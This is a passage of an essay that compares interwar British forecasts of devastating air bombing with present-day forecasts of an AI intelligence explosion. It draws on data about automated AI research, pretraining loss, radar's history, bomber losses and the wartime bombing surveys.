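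A twofold speed-up does not rule out a bottleneck later. If waiting for experiments takes up 40% of a project and AI cannot shorten the wait, then even unlimited labour can make the project at most 2.5 times faster. Davidson thinks the most plausible kind of bottleneck is one that appears only at higher speeds. He takes METR's statement that it foresees no bottlenecks as some evidence against one, but concludes that progress after full automation "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

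He divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, the second is stronger but still open to bottlenecks, and the third is slightly stronger. He argues that if AI labour did not cause the recent acceleration, AI must have become easier to improve, which would also make an intelligence explosion more likely.

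That argument is weaker if a single new technique caused the acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still active in late 2026, points out that the rate at which models improved roughly doubled once at each company, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's change. The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers, combined with models that reason at length before answering. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic made the same change later. A technique that each company can adopt only once would produce one period of faster but steady growth, so there would be no reason to expect growth to keep accelerating.

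### What AI agents do in AI research

OpenAI has published the most direct evidence on how much research labour AI supplies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, tracks what its own researchers delegate to coding agents and how often the agents finish without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

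| Estimated time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months, and the rate for the longer tasks rose faster. But the hours are estimates, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The increase overstates the agents' improvement if researchers learned which tasks suit agents, and understates it if they began handing over harder work. The data also leave out tasks that nobody would give to an agent.

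Success also varied with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that required watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that required writing the code that runs finished models. The work that agents do badly can hold up the rest of a project. If each task had a 46% chance of success, independent of the others, agents would complete three in a row only about 10% of the time. In practice researchers fix the failures, so agents can speed up research long before they can do it alone.

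OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. These answers allow a rough estimate of the weights in the bottleneck calculation. Suppose a team's output is the product of staff and computing power, each raised to an exponent equal to its weight, and the weights add up to 1. If losing 30% of the computing power reduces output as much as losing 40% of the staff, computing power has a weight of about 0.59 and staff 0.41. An r estimated from years when both inputs grew would then have to exceed about 2.4 for labour alone to cause an explosion.

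On the same assumptions, the agents raise a team's output by about 23%, far less than Davidson's twofold speed-up. The survey questions were hypothetical, and people who already have agents may find colleagues easier to replace than chips, so the answers may understate the value of research labour as a whole. But they suggest that the researchers closest to the work still regard computing power as scarce.

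### The acceleration in pretraining loss

A second kind of evidence concerns the results of research. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then measure its loss, or log-perplexity, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code.

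*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, loss falls more in six months than it did in the previous three years. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

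AI research by AI would produce a bend like this, but so would other causes. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. In gw's account, a new model around March 2026 then combined two years of ordinary human research, and OpenAI followed it with larger runs on unused computing power. gw treats this as the default explanation without insisting that it is right. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits gw's account of a long stall. If a company were catching up after a stall, its loss would fall steeply, but only temporarily.

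Measurement problems may also have affected the shape of the curve. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures do not correct for this. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is and thinks the data strengthen the case that AI progress is accelerating.

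A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also publishes Anthropic's loss curve, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) covers models that anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, capability still rose over time, at about half the speed of the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

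Broader measures show a smaller and earlier acceleration. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and the best score on it rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. On the fourth, which showed none, models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

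The 2026 bend in loss has no clear counterpart in the general indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have suggested this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. For now, loss supports a claim about only one stage of training at one company. Using it in the takeoff equation would require converting it into efficiency, and there is no agreed conversion factor.

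### Patel, Erdil and the case for slow institutions

Informed people have used the same evidence to forecast very different dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel abandoned his earlier view that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

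The researcher Ege Erdil gave longer timelines in a debate that Patel published two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. These estimates are compatible, because a late median still allows for some chance that an explosion brings full automation much sooner.

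Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dispute the importance of the dates. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work.

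A computer can check a proof in minutes, but a new idea for training a large model may need weeks of expensive computing before anyone knows whether it works. Patel's extrapolation is reasonable if AI research resembles mathematics, but success in mathematics is a poor guide to the pace of AI research if that research depends on slow experiments and on judging which problems are worth the computing power. OpenAI's results don't fit either description neatly, because agents did worst at writing code to run finished models, which is easier to test than many research ideas.

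Slow institutions would also delay an intelligence explosion less than they would delay its effects. An AI company has to reorganise only itself to speed up its own research. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was nearly universal inside the company but lower and more uneven outside it. AI could therefore improve quickly in a few laboratories while hospitals, ministries and armies changed much more slowly.

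### Where the resemblance to the bomber forecast holds

The planners derived their rate of 50 casualties per ton from about 21 tons of bombs and applied it to tens of thousands of tons. Forecasts of takeoff similarly extrapolate beyond their data. The loss data cover 13 models from one company, and only some of those came after the bend. Estimates of r come from years when people did most of the research and computing power grew quickly, but forecasters apply them to a time when AI would do the research on a nearly fixed stock of chips.

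Titmuss objected that casualties per ton would fall as people left the bombed areas. The returns to research could likewise fall as the easiest improvements run out, or as experiments become the scarce input. They could also rise if AI found methods that human researchers had overlooked. In the takeoff model, the size of such a change matters less than whether it moves r across 1.

Many forecasters say openly that their estimates are uncertain. Davidson warns readers that his numbers are invented and gives reasons to lower his estimates as well as to raise them. The British experts also knew that their figures were speculative, but other departments dropped that caution when they used them. gw similarly worries that many people will remember the steep line in METR's plot of the loss data without reading the analysis.

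The bomber forecasters also assumed that a quick attack would bring a quick victory. AI forecasters can make the same mistake by assuming that fast research will have fast effects on the world. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes that when AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, "not much about the world changed". Even inside an AI company, activity is a poor measure of results. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher's agents and chatbots produced more than 50 times as much text in June 2026 as in November 2025, but nobody suggests that research at OpenAI became 50 times faster.

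But the delay between AI gaining a capability and that capability having an effect can shrink. An organisation has to change less to use a system that can do a whole job than one that does a tenth of it. Software can also spread to new users faster than factories can build aircraft. Arguments about how slowly offices adopt new tools may not apply to a government that uses AI for a single secret purpose, such as a cyberattack.

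### What AI forecasters can check

Britain's planners got almost no new data on the bombing of cities between 1918 and the Spanish Civil War, whereas AI forecasters get new measurements every few months. These show whether agents are finishing longer tasks, whether companies need less computation for the same result, and whether progress has accelerated. Nobody could have tested a knock-out blow in stages without starting a war, but automation is arriving in stages, so researchers can observe what happens when AI does a quarter or half of the work before it does all of it.

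Frequent measurement helps most if researchers know what the measurements mean. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. In the takeoff model, an accelerating path and a slowing one still look almost the same for the first few doublings.

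Forecasts of slow progress have failed too. Patel replaced his earlier timeline in less than a year. Davidson, who has modelled takeoff in detail, writes that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster. He thinks the evidence already contradicts the economists who expected computing power to block any speed-up from extra labour. They too had applied a relationship from one setting to another, in this case the way labour and capital combine in an ordinary economy.

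## Did the bomber get through? Radar, fighters and escorts

The forecast of a knock-out blow depended on the claim that no defence could stop the bombers. Stanley Baldwin, a senior member of the coalition government who had twice been prime minister, made the best-known case for that claim in the House of Commons on 10 November 1932.

### Baldwin's argument

Baldwin (1932), in *A Fear for the Future*, asked his listeners to imagine any large town within reach of an aerodrome. To protect it, the defenders would have to divide the surrounding air into sectors. Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so each sector would contain between ten and several hundred cubic miles. He asked his listeners to picture 100 cubic miles full of cloud and fog, and to work out how many fighters it would take to have much chance of catching the odd aircraft flying through. He said "It cannot be done", and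 that no expert in Europe would say it could. He concluded that the only defence was to kill more women and children, more quickly, than the enemy did. Attlee, who had opened the debate for the Labour opposition, also believed there was no defence against air warfare at the time.

The geometry is sound, and Baldwin's figure was modest. A block of air 20,000 feet high with a volume of 100 cubic miles covers a square only about five miles across. The air within 15 miles of central London, up to the same height, is about 2,700 cubic miles.

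Suppose a fighter pilot in cloud can see 200 yards in every direction and flies at 200 miles an hour. He searches about 0.14 cubic miles a minute, so he needs about 12 hours to search Baldwin's 100 cubic miles. A bomber flying at 170 miles an hour crosses that block in less than two minutes. The defenders would therefore need several hundred fighters to search this small part of the sky in time. But in clear air, if the pilot can see two miles, he can search the whole block in less than three minutes. Baldwin's argument was much stronger for cloud and darkness than for a clear day. Cloud would also hide the town from the bomber, a difficulty that Baldwin did not mention.

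His slogan, that the bomber will always get through, merged three claims:

- Some bombers will reach their targets.
- Enough bombers will reach them, again and again, to do serious damage.
- Bombers that reach their targets will win the war.

Baldwin's calculation about cloud supports only the claim that some bombers will arrive. If the defenders shoot down one bomber in ten, the other nine get through that day, but the attacker may run out of bombers within weeks. Yet earlier in the speech Baldwin had asked whose morale the first raids would shatter quickest, and he ended it by predicting that the next war would wipe out European civilisation.

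### Why faster bombers had weakened the defence

Britain already had a plan for defending London, and *Retrenchment and Air Defence*, a chapter of the British official history of home defence, describes the 1923 version. Fighters would operate in a zone about 15 miles deep, curving around London from Duxford, near Cambridge, to Salisbury Plain. The planners put this zone well back from the coast so that the fighters could climb while the bombers were still approaching. Sound locators on the coast and a belt of observers further inland would give warning.

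The plan depended on slow bombers. According to *Disarmament and Rearmament*, the next chapter of the history, the commander of London's defences in 1918 could order his fighters up as raiders crossed the coast and still have some hope of intercepting them. By the early 1930s bombers flew twice as fast. The table shows how much warning London would get if observers first saw the bombers at the coast, about 54 miles away at Hastings, or if something detected them 100 miles away.

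| Speed of the bombers | Warning if seen at the coast | Warning if detected at 100 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 85 miles an hour, typical of 1918 | 38 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 170 miles an hour | 19 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 250 miles an hour, typical of 1940 | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |

A fighter that climbs at an average of 2,000 feet a minute needs ten minutes to reach 20,000 feet. Assume that observers need to report the raid, commanders to give the order and pilots to take off, and that this adds five minutes. If the bombers fly at 250 miles an hour and are first sighted at the coast, the fighters are still at 16,000 feet when the bombs fall on London. With detection 100 miles from London, the bombers are still 37 miles away when the fighters reach 20,000 feet, which leaves nine minutes to find and attack them.

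Without earlier warning, the RAF would have had to keep fighters in the air whenever an attack seemed possible, which would soon have worn out the squadrons. To get that warning, the government built concrete "acoustic mirrors" that collected the noise of distant engines, including one 200 feet long at Hythe in Kent, but the results were disappointing. Sound also takes more than a minute and a half to travel 20 miles, and in that time a bomber flying at 250 miles an hour moves between six and seven miles. Researchers considered detecting the heat of engines, the electrical effects of their ignition systems and disturbances in magnetic fields, but found serious faults in every method. The official history concludes that Baldwin "had reason on his side" in 1932.

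Baldwin's remark about experts needs more qualification. Jordan, in *The Air Defence of Great Britain*, argues that RAF officers who thought defence possible won the internal argument early in the interwar period, although Trenchard wanted only a token force of fighters. Jordan also cites the historian John Ferris's judgement that British air defence was the best in the world by 1934. But according to the official history, in 1932 the part-time army units that were to operate the guns and searchlights had only about a third of the men they would need in a war. These judgements are compatible, since the best air defence in the world could still have been poor. Baldwin had also chosen a hard case. An officer could agree that nobody would find a stray bomber in cloud and still expect to break up a large raid on a clear day.

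### From the Daventry test to Chain Home

In 1934 an Air Ministry official reviewed the ministry's research on air defence and found only 53 files, mostly on acoustic mirrors and barrage balloons. According to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*, he warned his director, Harry Wimperis, that without new help from science Britain was likely to lose any war that began in the next ten years. Wimperis proposed a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard, a chemist. He also asked Robert Watson-Watt of the National Physical Laboratory whether radio waves could damage an aircraft or injure its crew, like the "death rays" of popular stories.

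Watson-Watt reported that they could not, but suggested using radio to locate aircraft. In his research, he measured the height of an electrically charged layer of the atmosphere by sending up radio pulses and timing their echoes. An aircraft might return an echo too. Radio waves travel at about 186,000 miles a second, so an echo from 80 miles away arrives in less than a thousandth of a second. A bomber moves only a few inches in that time, so radio avoids the delay that spoiled location by sound.

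Hugh Dowding, who ran research and development for the RAF, asked for evidence that an aircraft would reflect enough radio energy to be detected. On 26 February 1935, Watson-Watt's team used the beam from the Daventry radio station and set up a receiver about six miles away. A Heyford bomber flew back and forth at 6,000 feet. One run was disappointing, but the other three produced clear echoes up to eight miles away. The station sent a continuous wave instead of pulses, so the test showed that radio could detect an aircraft but did not measure how far away it was.

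Dowding then obtained more money than the scientists had first requested. By July an experimental station on the Suffolk coast could easily detect an aircraft 25 miles away, and practised observers could see echoes at 35 or 40 miles. The government approved five stations around the Thames Estuary that year, the first of a chain of about twenty. Building them took longer than expected, and in the summer of 1937 only one worked satisfactorily. The Air Ministry decided to go ahead with the whole chain anyway, because waiting for the first five would have delayed completion until at least the spring of 1940.

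The network, called Chain Home, was ready when heavy attacks began in 1940. *The Battle of Britain* (Dowding, 1946), a despatch that the former head of Fighter Command wrote in 1941, gives the stations' average effective range as about 80 miles and the best as nearly 200. The Chain Home stations could not detect aircraft below 1,000 feet. Smaller stations with a range of about 30 miles covered that gap, but could not measure height accurately.

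If a station at Hastings detected bombers 80 miles out on a direct course for London, they still had 134 miles to fly, which took 32 minutes at 250 miles an hour. Fighters that needed 15 minutes to get ready and climb could meet the bombers over the sea.

### How the control system used the warning

Radar stations could report approaching aircraft, but fighters still had to be directed to them. Penley's *Early Radar History* describes the plan for stations to telephone their readings to a central operations room, where staff combined them with reports from the Observer Corps, volunteers who tracked aircraft by eye and ear. Chain Home faced out to sea, so only the volunteers could follow a raid once it had crossed the coast. The central headquarters then sent the combined picture to group and sector controllers, who ordered the fighters up, according to Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves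 The Day*. The controllers guided the pilots towards the enemy by radio.

This system made false Baldwin's premise that defenders had to search all the air around a town. If controllers could place a raid within a box four miles square and one mile deep, pilots had 16 cubic miles to search instead of 2,700. They could also wait on the ground until they were needed. But pilots still had to see a bomber to shoot at it, so cloud and darkness continued to protect bombers.

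Radar became useful quickly partly because Britain had been working on air defence since the early 1920s. Jordan points out that the RAF already had a system for commanding its fighters when radar information became available. It also had the Observer Corps. A country that had accepted in 1932 that defence was hopeless, and had abandoned both, would have got much less from radar.

### Why fighters became faster than bombers again

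Early warning would have helped little if fighters could not catch the bombers. Around 1932, designers were making large aircraft faster with streamlined single wings and several engines, while most fighters were still biplanes. For a few years, new bombers could match or outrun the fighters meant to stop them. But designers could use the same methods on fighters.

The Gloster Gauntlet, a biplane fighter of the mid-1930s, could reach 230 miles an hour, and the Air Ministry expected 255 from its successor. In 1934 the ministry began drawing up more demanding specifications. Sydney Camm at Hawker and Reginald Mitchell at Supermarine were designing monoplane fighters, drawing partly on experience from international air races. These became the Hurricane, which flew at more than 300 miles an hour, and the Spitfire, which reached about 350.

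The difference matters most in a chase. If a bomber flying at 250 miles an hour has a ten-mile lead, a fighter capable of 255 would need two hours to catch it, by which time the raid would be over, while one capable of 350 would need six minutes.

The new fighters almost arrived too late. In 1935 an Air Ministry officer, Ralph Sorley, urged his superiors to prepare for production before the prototypes had flown. They refused, but accepted his advice to fit eight guns instead of four. By the Munich crisis of 1938, only small numbers of Hurricanes and Spitfires had reached the squadrons.

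The Air Staff also still believed that bombers were the best defence. Its 1935 expansion plan provided for 70 bomber squadrons at home and 35 fighter squadrons. The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* describes how Thomas Inskip, who became minister for the coordination of defence in 1936, chose to buy more fighters than the RAF had requested. Fighters were cheaper and easier to build than bombers. Inskip wanted Britain to survive a knock-out blow in the first few weeks and then use its command of the sea to wear Germany down. He took the threat of bombing seriously, but did not conclude that the only answer was to bomb the enemy first.

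### The Battle of Britain and the switch to night bombing

Dowding had expected to defeat raids on Britain with very small losses, because German fighters could not reach England from Germany and the bombers would therefore have to come without escorts. The fall of France in June 1940 gave Germany airfields just across the Channel, from which fighters could protect the bombers against the British defences. Dowding estimated in his despatch (The London Gazette, 1946) that the Germans sent an average of about four fighters for every bomber during the battle that followed.

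Britain also came close to using up its fighters before the battle. It lost 250 Hurricanes in France between 8 and 18 May 1940. At the start of the war, its factories had been producing about two a day. Dowding personally persuaded the War Cabinet to send no more fighters to France, except to cover the final evacuation.

In Dowding's account, the Germans wanted to weaken Fighter Command enough for an army to cross the Channel. The battle was therefore not a straightforward test of the knock-out blow, which was supposed to make invasion unnecessary. German aircraft attacked shipping and coastal targets, then fighter airfields inland, and then London. They also bombed radar stations, but the RAF Museum's *RADAR* notes that by August the German air force commander, Hermann Göring, thought these attacks were ineffective and decided to concentrate on cities. He did not understand how much the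 defence depended on radar, so the British succeeded partly because of German mistakes.

Many German bombers got through in daylight, as Baldwin had predicted, and reached targets including London. But Dowding writes that the Germans abandoned mass daylight attacks by heavy bombers because of "shattering losses".

The Luftwaffe then sent most of its bombers at night. Watson-Watt had predicted this in February 1936, reasoning that good detection by day would drive an enemy to attack in darkness or cloud. Dowding's successor wrote in The London Gazette that radar and the Observer Corps could track a raid accurately enough for interception by day, but not by night. Night fighters needed their own radar and better direction from the ground, and both were still being developed. According to the official history, the scientists had been right to give priority to Chain Home, because delaying it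 would have lost the Battle of Britain.

Most night bombers therefore got through during the Blitz, and for those months Baldwin's description was accurate again. Even then, the defences had some effect beyond the aircraft they destroyed. Dowding reports that on some nights up to 60% of the bombers heading for London from the south never reached it, because their crews bombed open country or the outer edge of the anti-aircraft barrage and went home.

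### The arithmetic of losses over Germany

When Britain and the United States bombed Germany, Germany defended itself much as Britain had. It built its own radar network and directed fighters against the bombers by day and night.

An air force can lose very few bombers on each mission and still lose most of its crews. If it loses 5% on every mission, only about 21% of crews (0.95^30) will still be flying after 30 missions, a normal tour of duty in the RAF's Bomber Command. The table applies the same calculation to actual loss rates, assuming for simplicity that every mission is equally dangerous.

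| Operations | Loss per mission | Still flying after 30 missions | Missions until half are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber Command, whole war | 2.3% | 50% | 30 |
| Bomber Command over Germany, November 1943 to March 1944 | 5.1% | 21% | 13 |
| American raid on Schweinfurt and Regensburg, August 1943 | 16% | 0.5% | 4 |
| American raid on Schweinfurt, October 1943 | 26% | 0.01% | 2 to 3 |

The Schweinfurt raids tested the American belief that bombers in close formation could defend themselves with their own guns. On 17 August 1943, 376 B-17 bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt and an aircraft factory at Regensburg, deep inside Germany and beyond the range of their escorts. Sixty did not return. On 14 October, 291 bombers went back to Schweinfurt, and the Americans lost 77, including some that reached England but were beyond repair. Another 121 were damaged.

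The bombers hit their targets on both days, and the October raid interrupted production. The raids succeeded if judged only by whether the bombers got through, but no air force could have repeated them every week. The Americans stopped sending unescorted bombers deep into Germany until February 1944.

Whether a bombing campaign can continue depends on how quickly factories can replace aircraft and schools can train crews, as well as on the losses that enemy defences inflict. Suppose 800 bombers fly ten missions in a month and lose 5% each time. Replacing the losses after every mission takes 400 new aircraft that month and, with seven men in each, 2,800 new airmen. Bomber Command lost 8,325 aircraft on missions during the war, yet it continued to grow. A theory of victory within weeks leaves no time for such replacements to affect the outcome.

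The Americans resumed deep daylight raids in February 1944 with fighters that could accompany the bombers much further. The most important was the P-51 Mustang, which carried extra fuel in tanks that the pilot could drop before a fight. Before the war, many airmen had doubted that a fighter could carry enough fuel for such a journey and still match the defenders' fighters. The escorts also sought out German fighters in the air and on the ground. Germany had to defend its factories, and it lost experienced pilots faster than it could replace them.

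This success partly supports the interwar theorists. The Americans needed Douhet's command of the air before they could bomb freely, and they won it much as Mitchell had suggested, by bombing targets that the enemy's fighters had to defend. It gives less support to the slogan. The bombers could keep returning because their side had defeated the enemy's fighters, which took years of production and fighting.

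### The V-2, which nobody could intercept

The German V-2 rocket comes closest to the weapon Baldwin feared, since no defence could stop it once it was in the air. It travelled faster than sound, so people on the ground could not hear it coming. The first to hit Britain fell on Chiswick, in west London, on 8 September 1944 and killed three people. Two days earlier, Britain's Vice-Chiefs of Staff had concluded that people need no longer expect rocket attacks on London. *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of the official history, explains that they thought the Allied advance through France and Belgium had removed the threat. An intelligence officer pointed out that rockets could still reach London from the western Netherlands.

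General Frederick Pile, who commanded Britain's anti-aircraft guns, wanted to fire a curtain of shells into a rocket's predicted path. His staff estimated that 150 shells would have one chance in 50 of destroying it. Another scientific adviser put the odds at one in 100, and Watson-Watt put them at one in 1,000. A panel later thought that 400 shells might raise the odds to one in 30. The Chiefs of Staff decided against a trial.

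*The Long-Range Rocket Offensive*, an appendix to the history, counts 1,403 rockets launched at Britain, of which 1,115 landed in the country or just offshore. Only 517 landed in the London region, or 38% of those aimed at the capital. The rest fell short, went astray or failed in flight. The rockets killed about 2,700 people and seriously injured 6,500.

Each rocket carried about a ton of explosive, so London received less than three tons a day on average over nearly seven months. The planners of 1937 had feared about 600 tons a day. A rocket that hit the London region killed four or five people on average, about as many as Titmuss found for a ton of ordinary bombs in a large city. The rockets were impossible to intercept, but that did not make their explosive more destructive. London's population was rising by about 10,000 a week in January 1945, as people who had left during the earlier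 flying-bomb attacks came home.

The Allies could still attack the rockets before launch. Their advance through France had broken up the German supply system, and rockets corroded in makeshift depots. The Germans scrapped about 500 and began moving new ones straight from the factory to the launching areas, which limited how many they could fire. British fighter-bombers attacked a wood in The Hague 38 times on 21 and 22 February 1945, and only one rocket reached Britain between the evening of the 23rd and the morning of the 26th. On 3 March, however, British bombers aiming at the same wood hit a crowded district about a mile away.

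The V-2 arrived late in the war, when Germany was already losing on land, and it was expensive for the small load it carried. It is therefore weak evidence of what an unstoppable weapon could do in larger numbers or with a nuclear warhead. But it does show that a weapon can reach its target without winning the war. The last rocket landed in Kent on 27 March 1945. The launching units then withdrew to Germany, chiefly because they feared capture by the advancing Allied armies.

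## What bombing did to Germany and Japan: the findings of the surveys

Before the war, RAF planners underestimated how hard it would be for bombers that got past the defences to find and hit their targets. Cox's *Reaping the Whirlwind* describes a plan to attack 19 coking plants and 26 power stations in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. The planners expected 3,000 sorties (flights by one aircraft) to paralyse Germany's ability to make war, with the loss of only 176 bombers.

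### How few crews found their targets

For the first two years of the war, the RAF relied mainly on its crews to report what their night raids had achieved. By 1941 some bombers carried a camera that took a picture when the bombs fell. Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, asked an economist on his staff, David Bensusan-Butt, to compare these pictures with the crews' claims. Butt examined about 650 photographs from 100 raids in June and July 1941.

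His report found that only about one in five of the aircraft sent out had come within five miles of the target. Among crews who reported bombing a target in Germany, the proportion was one in four. Over the Ruhr it was one in ten, and on moonless or hazy nights one in fifteen. A crew that came within five miles could still have missed a factory by several miles. A circle with a five-mile radius covers almost 80 square miles, and if bombs fell evenly over it, only about one in 700 would land within 1,000 feet of the centre.

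The pre-war plan for the Ruhr allowed about 67 sorties for each plant. At the accuracy Butt found there, about seven of those would have come within five miles of their target.

Churchill told Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, that it was "an awful thought" that perhaps three-quarters of the bombs went astray. But the British army could not yet return to the Continent, and bombing was the only direct way to attack Germany. In February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to concentrate on industrial cities and the will of their inhabitants. Crews could find a city more easily than a single factory. Poor accuracy pushed the RAF towards the attack on civilians that Douhet had recommended for other reasons. Arthur Harris took over Bomber Command that month. According to the historian Andrew Knapp, he wanted the government to say publicly that its aims included "the killing of German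 workers", but the Air Ministry refused.

Butt's figures cover the summer of 1941, and the RAF later improved on them. Crews began navigating with radio beams from Britain, and selected aircraft flew ahead to mark the target with flares and fires. In May 1942 Harris gathered a thousand bombers, many from training units, for one raid on Cologne. Cox reports that the raid destroyed 600 acres of the city.

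American crews flew by day and aimed at particular factories, as the theory of the industrial web required. United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1987), the US Air University's reprint of the official American study's summary reports, reports that only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precise targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The monthly figure peaked at 70% in February 1945. Before the war, a few well-trained crews had done much better on practice ranges, but over Germany crews faced cloud, smoke screens and anti-aircraft fire. They also bombed in formation to protect themselves from fighters, so their bombs fell in a wide pattern, only part of which could cover a small target.

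### Who carried out the surveys

The Secretary of War set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey in November 1944 on President Roosevelt's orders. Its directors were civilians, including the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, and it had places for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men. Its teams followed close behind the front to save German records, which they found in safes, barns and caves, and twice in coffins. Four team members were killed. The teams inspected several hundred factories, cities and other sites, and interrogated almost all of Germany's surviving political and military leaders. They had no access to targets in Soviet-held areas.

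The army's airmen hoped to become a separate service after the war, so they had a strong interest in the survey's findings. According to Henderson (2006), quoted in the online compilation *Strategic Bombing Survey (Europe)*, Galbraith had to fight to publish his report on the German economy without changes that would have hidden its main points. Many of the survey's other officers disliked his conclusions.

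Britain started later. The British Bombing Survey Unit began in June 1945, with Solly Zuckerman as scientific director. The University of East Anglia's *Planning Committee on Bombing Research. Documents*, a list of archived papers, shows that officials were still drafting the investigation's purposes in July and working out its staffing in August. According to the university's *British Bombing Survey Unit*, a catalogue of Zuckerman's papers, the unit mainly studied transport, oil and the German economy. Zuckerman was not neutral, because he had urged the Allies in 1944 to bomb the railways before the Normandy landings. His unit gave much of the credit for Germany's economic collapse to attacks on transport.

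The RAF also had a reputation to protect. In 1947 Norman Bottomley, who as deputy chief of the Air Staff had issued the 1942 order to attack cities, wrote *Some comments on the report of the British Bombing Survey Unit*, and Zuckerman added his own views to a copy. The report did not appear as a book until 1998, under the title *The strategic air war against Germany, 1939-1945*.

### Why German arms production kept rising

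German arms production roughly tripled in the two and a half years after Albert Speer became armaments minister in early 1942. An index that sets output in January and February 1942 at 100 reached 322 in July 1944. Over much the same period, the RAF went from dropping 46,000 tons of bombs a year in 1941 to 676,000 tons in 1944.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey explains the rise mainly by Germany's unused capacity. Hitler had planned a series of short campaigns, and in September 1941 he was so sure of beating the Soviet Union that he ordered large cuts in war production. Much of German industry worked only one shift a day throughout the war, and fewer women worked in it than in the First World War. Belief in a short war had left the country with spare machines, spare labour and full warehouses, which later helped it withstand a long bombing campaign.

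The raids on ball-bearing factories were the clearest test of the industrial web. Most machines with moving parts need bearings, and about half of Germany's came from plants around Schweinfurt. After the first raid, in August 1943, production there fell to 35% of its earlier level. The Americans lost so many bombers in the second raid, in October, that they stayed away for four months. German officials used the time to spread production over more sites and redesign equipment to use other kinds of bearing, and they also drew on large stocks. Machine tools survived much better than the buildings around them. By the autumn of 1944 production had returned to its old level, and the survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production.

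The American planners were right that Germany could not fight without bearings, but they did not foresee how well it could manage with fewer for a while. The attack was light, at about 12,000 tons of bombs, or half of one per cent of the Allied total. It therefore doesn't show what steady bombing of the same plants would have done.

The aircraft industry recovered even faster. In the last week of February 1944, the Americans dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on aircraft plants, yet the German air force accepted more new aircraft in March than in January. It accepted 39,807 in all of 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. This comparison exaggerates the growth of German air power, because factories had switched to smaller aircraft. Meilinger's *Winged Defence* puts bombers at more than half of production in 1942 and 18% in 1944. The American survey could not establish what had happened to many of the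 new fighters. It suggested that some never flew because they lacked fuel or pilots, and that some might have existed only on paper.

### The collapse of oil and transport

Germany made nearly all its aviation fuel in a small number of synthetic oil plants. The Allies first attacked them in force in May 1944, when German fighters could no longer stop large daylight raids. From September the Allies also bombed railways and canals inside Germany much more heavily. The table uses figures from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey.

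| Output | Spring or summer 1944 | Autumn 1944 | December 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation fuel from synthetic plants, tons a month | 175,000 (April) | 5,000 (September) | Partly recovered |
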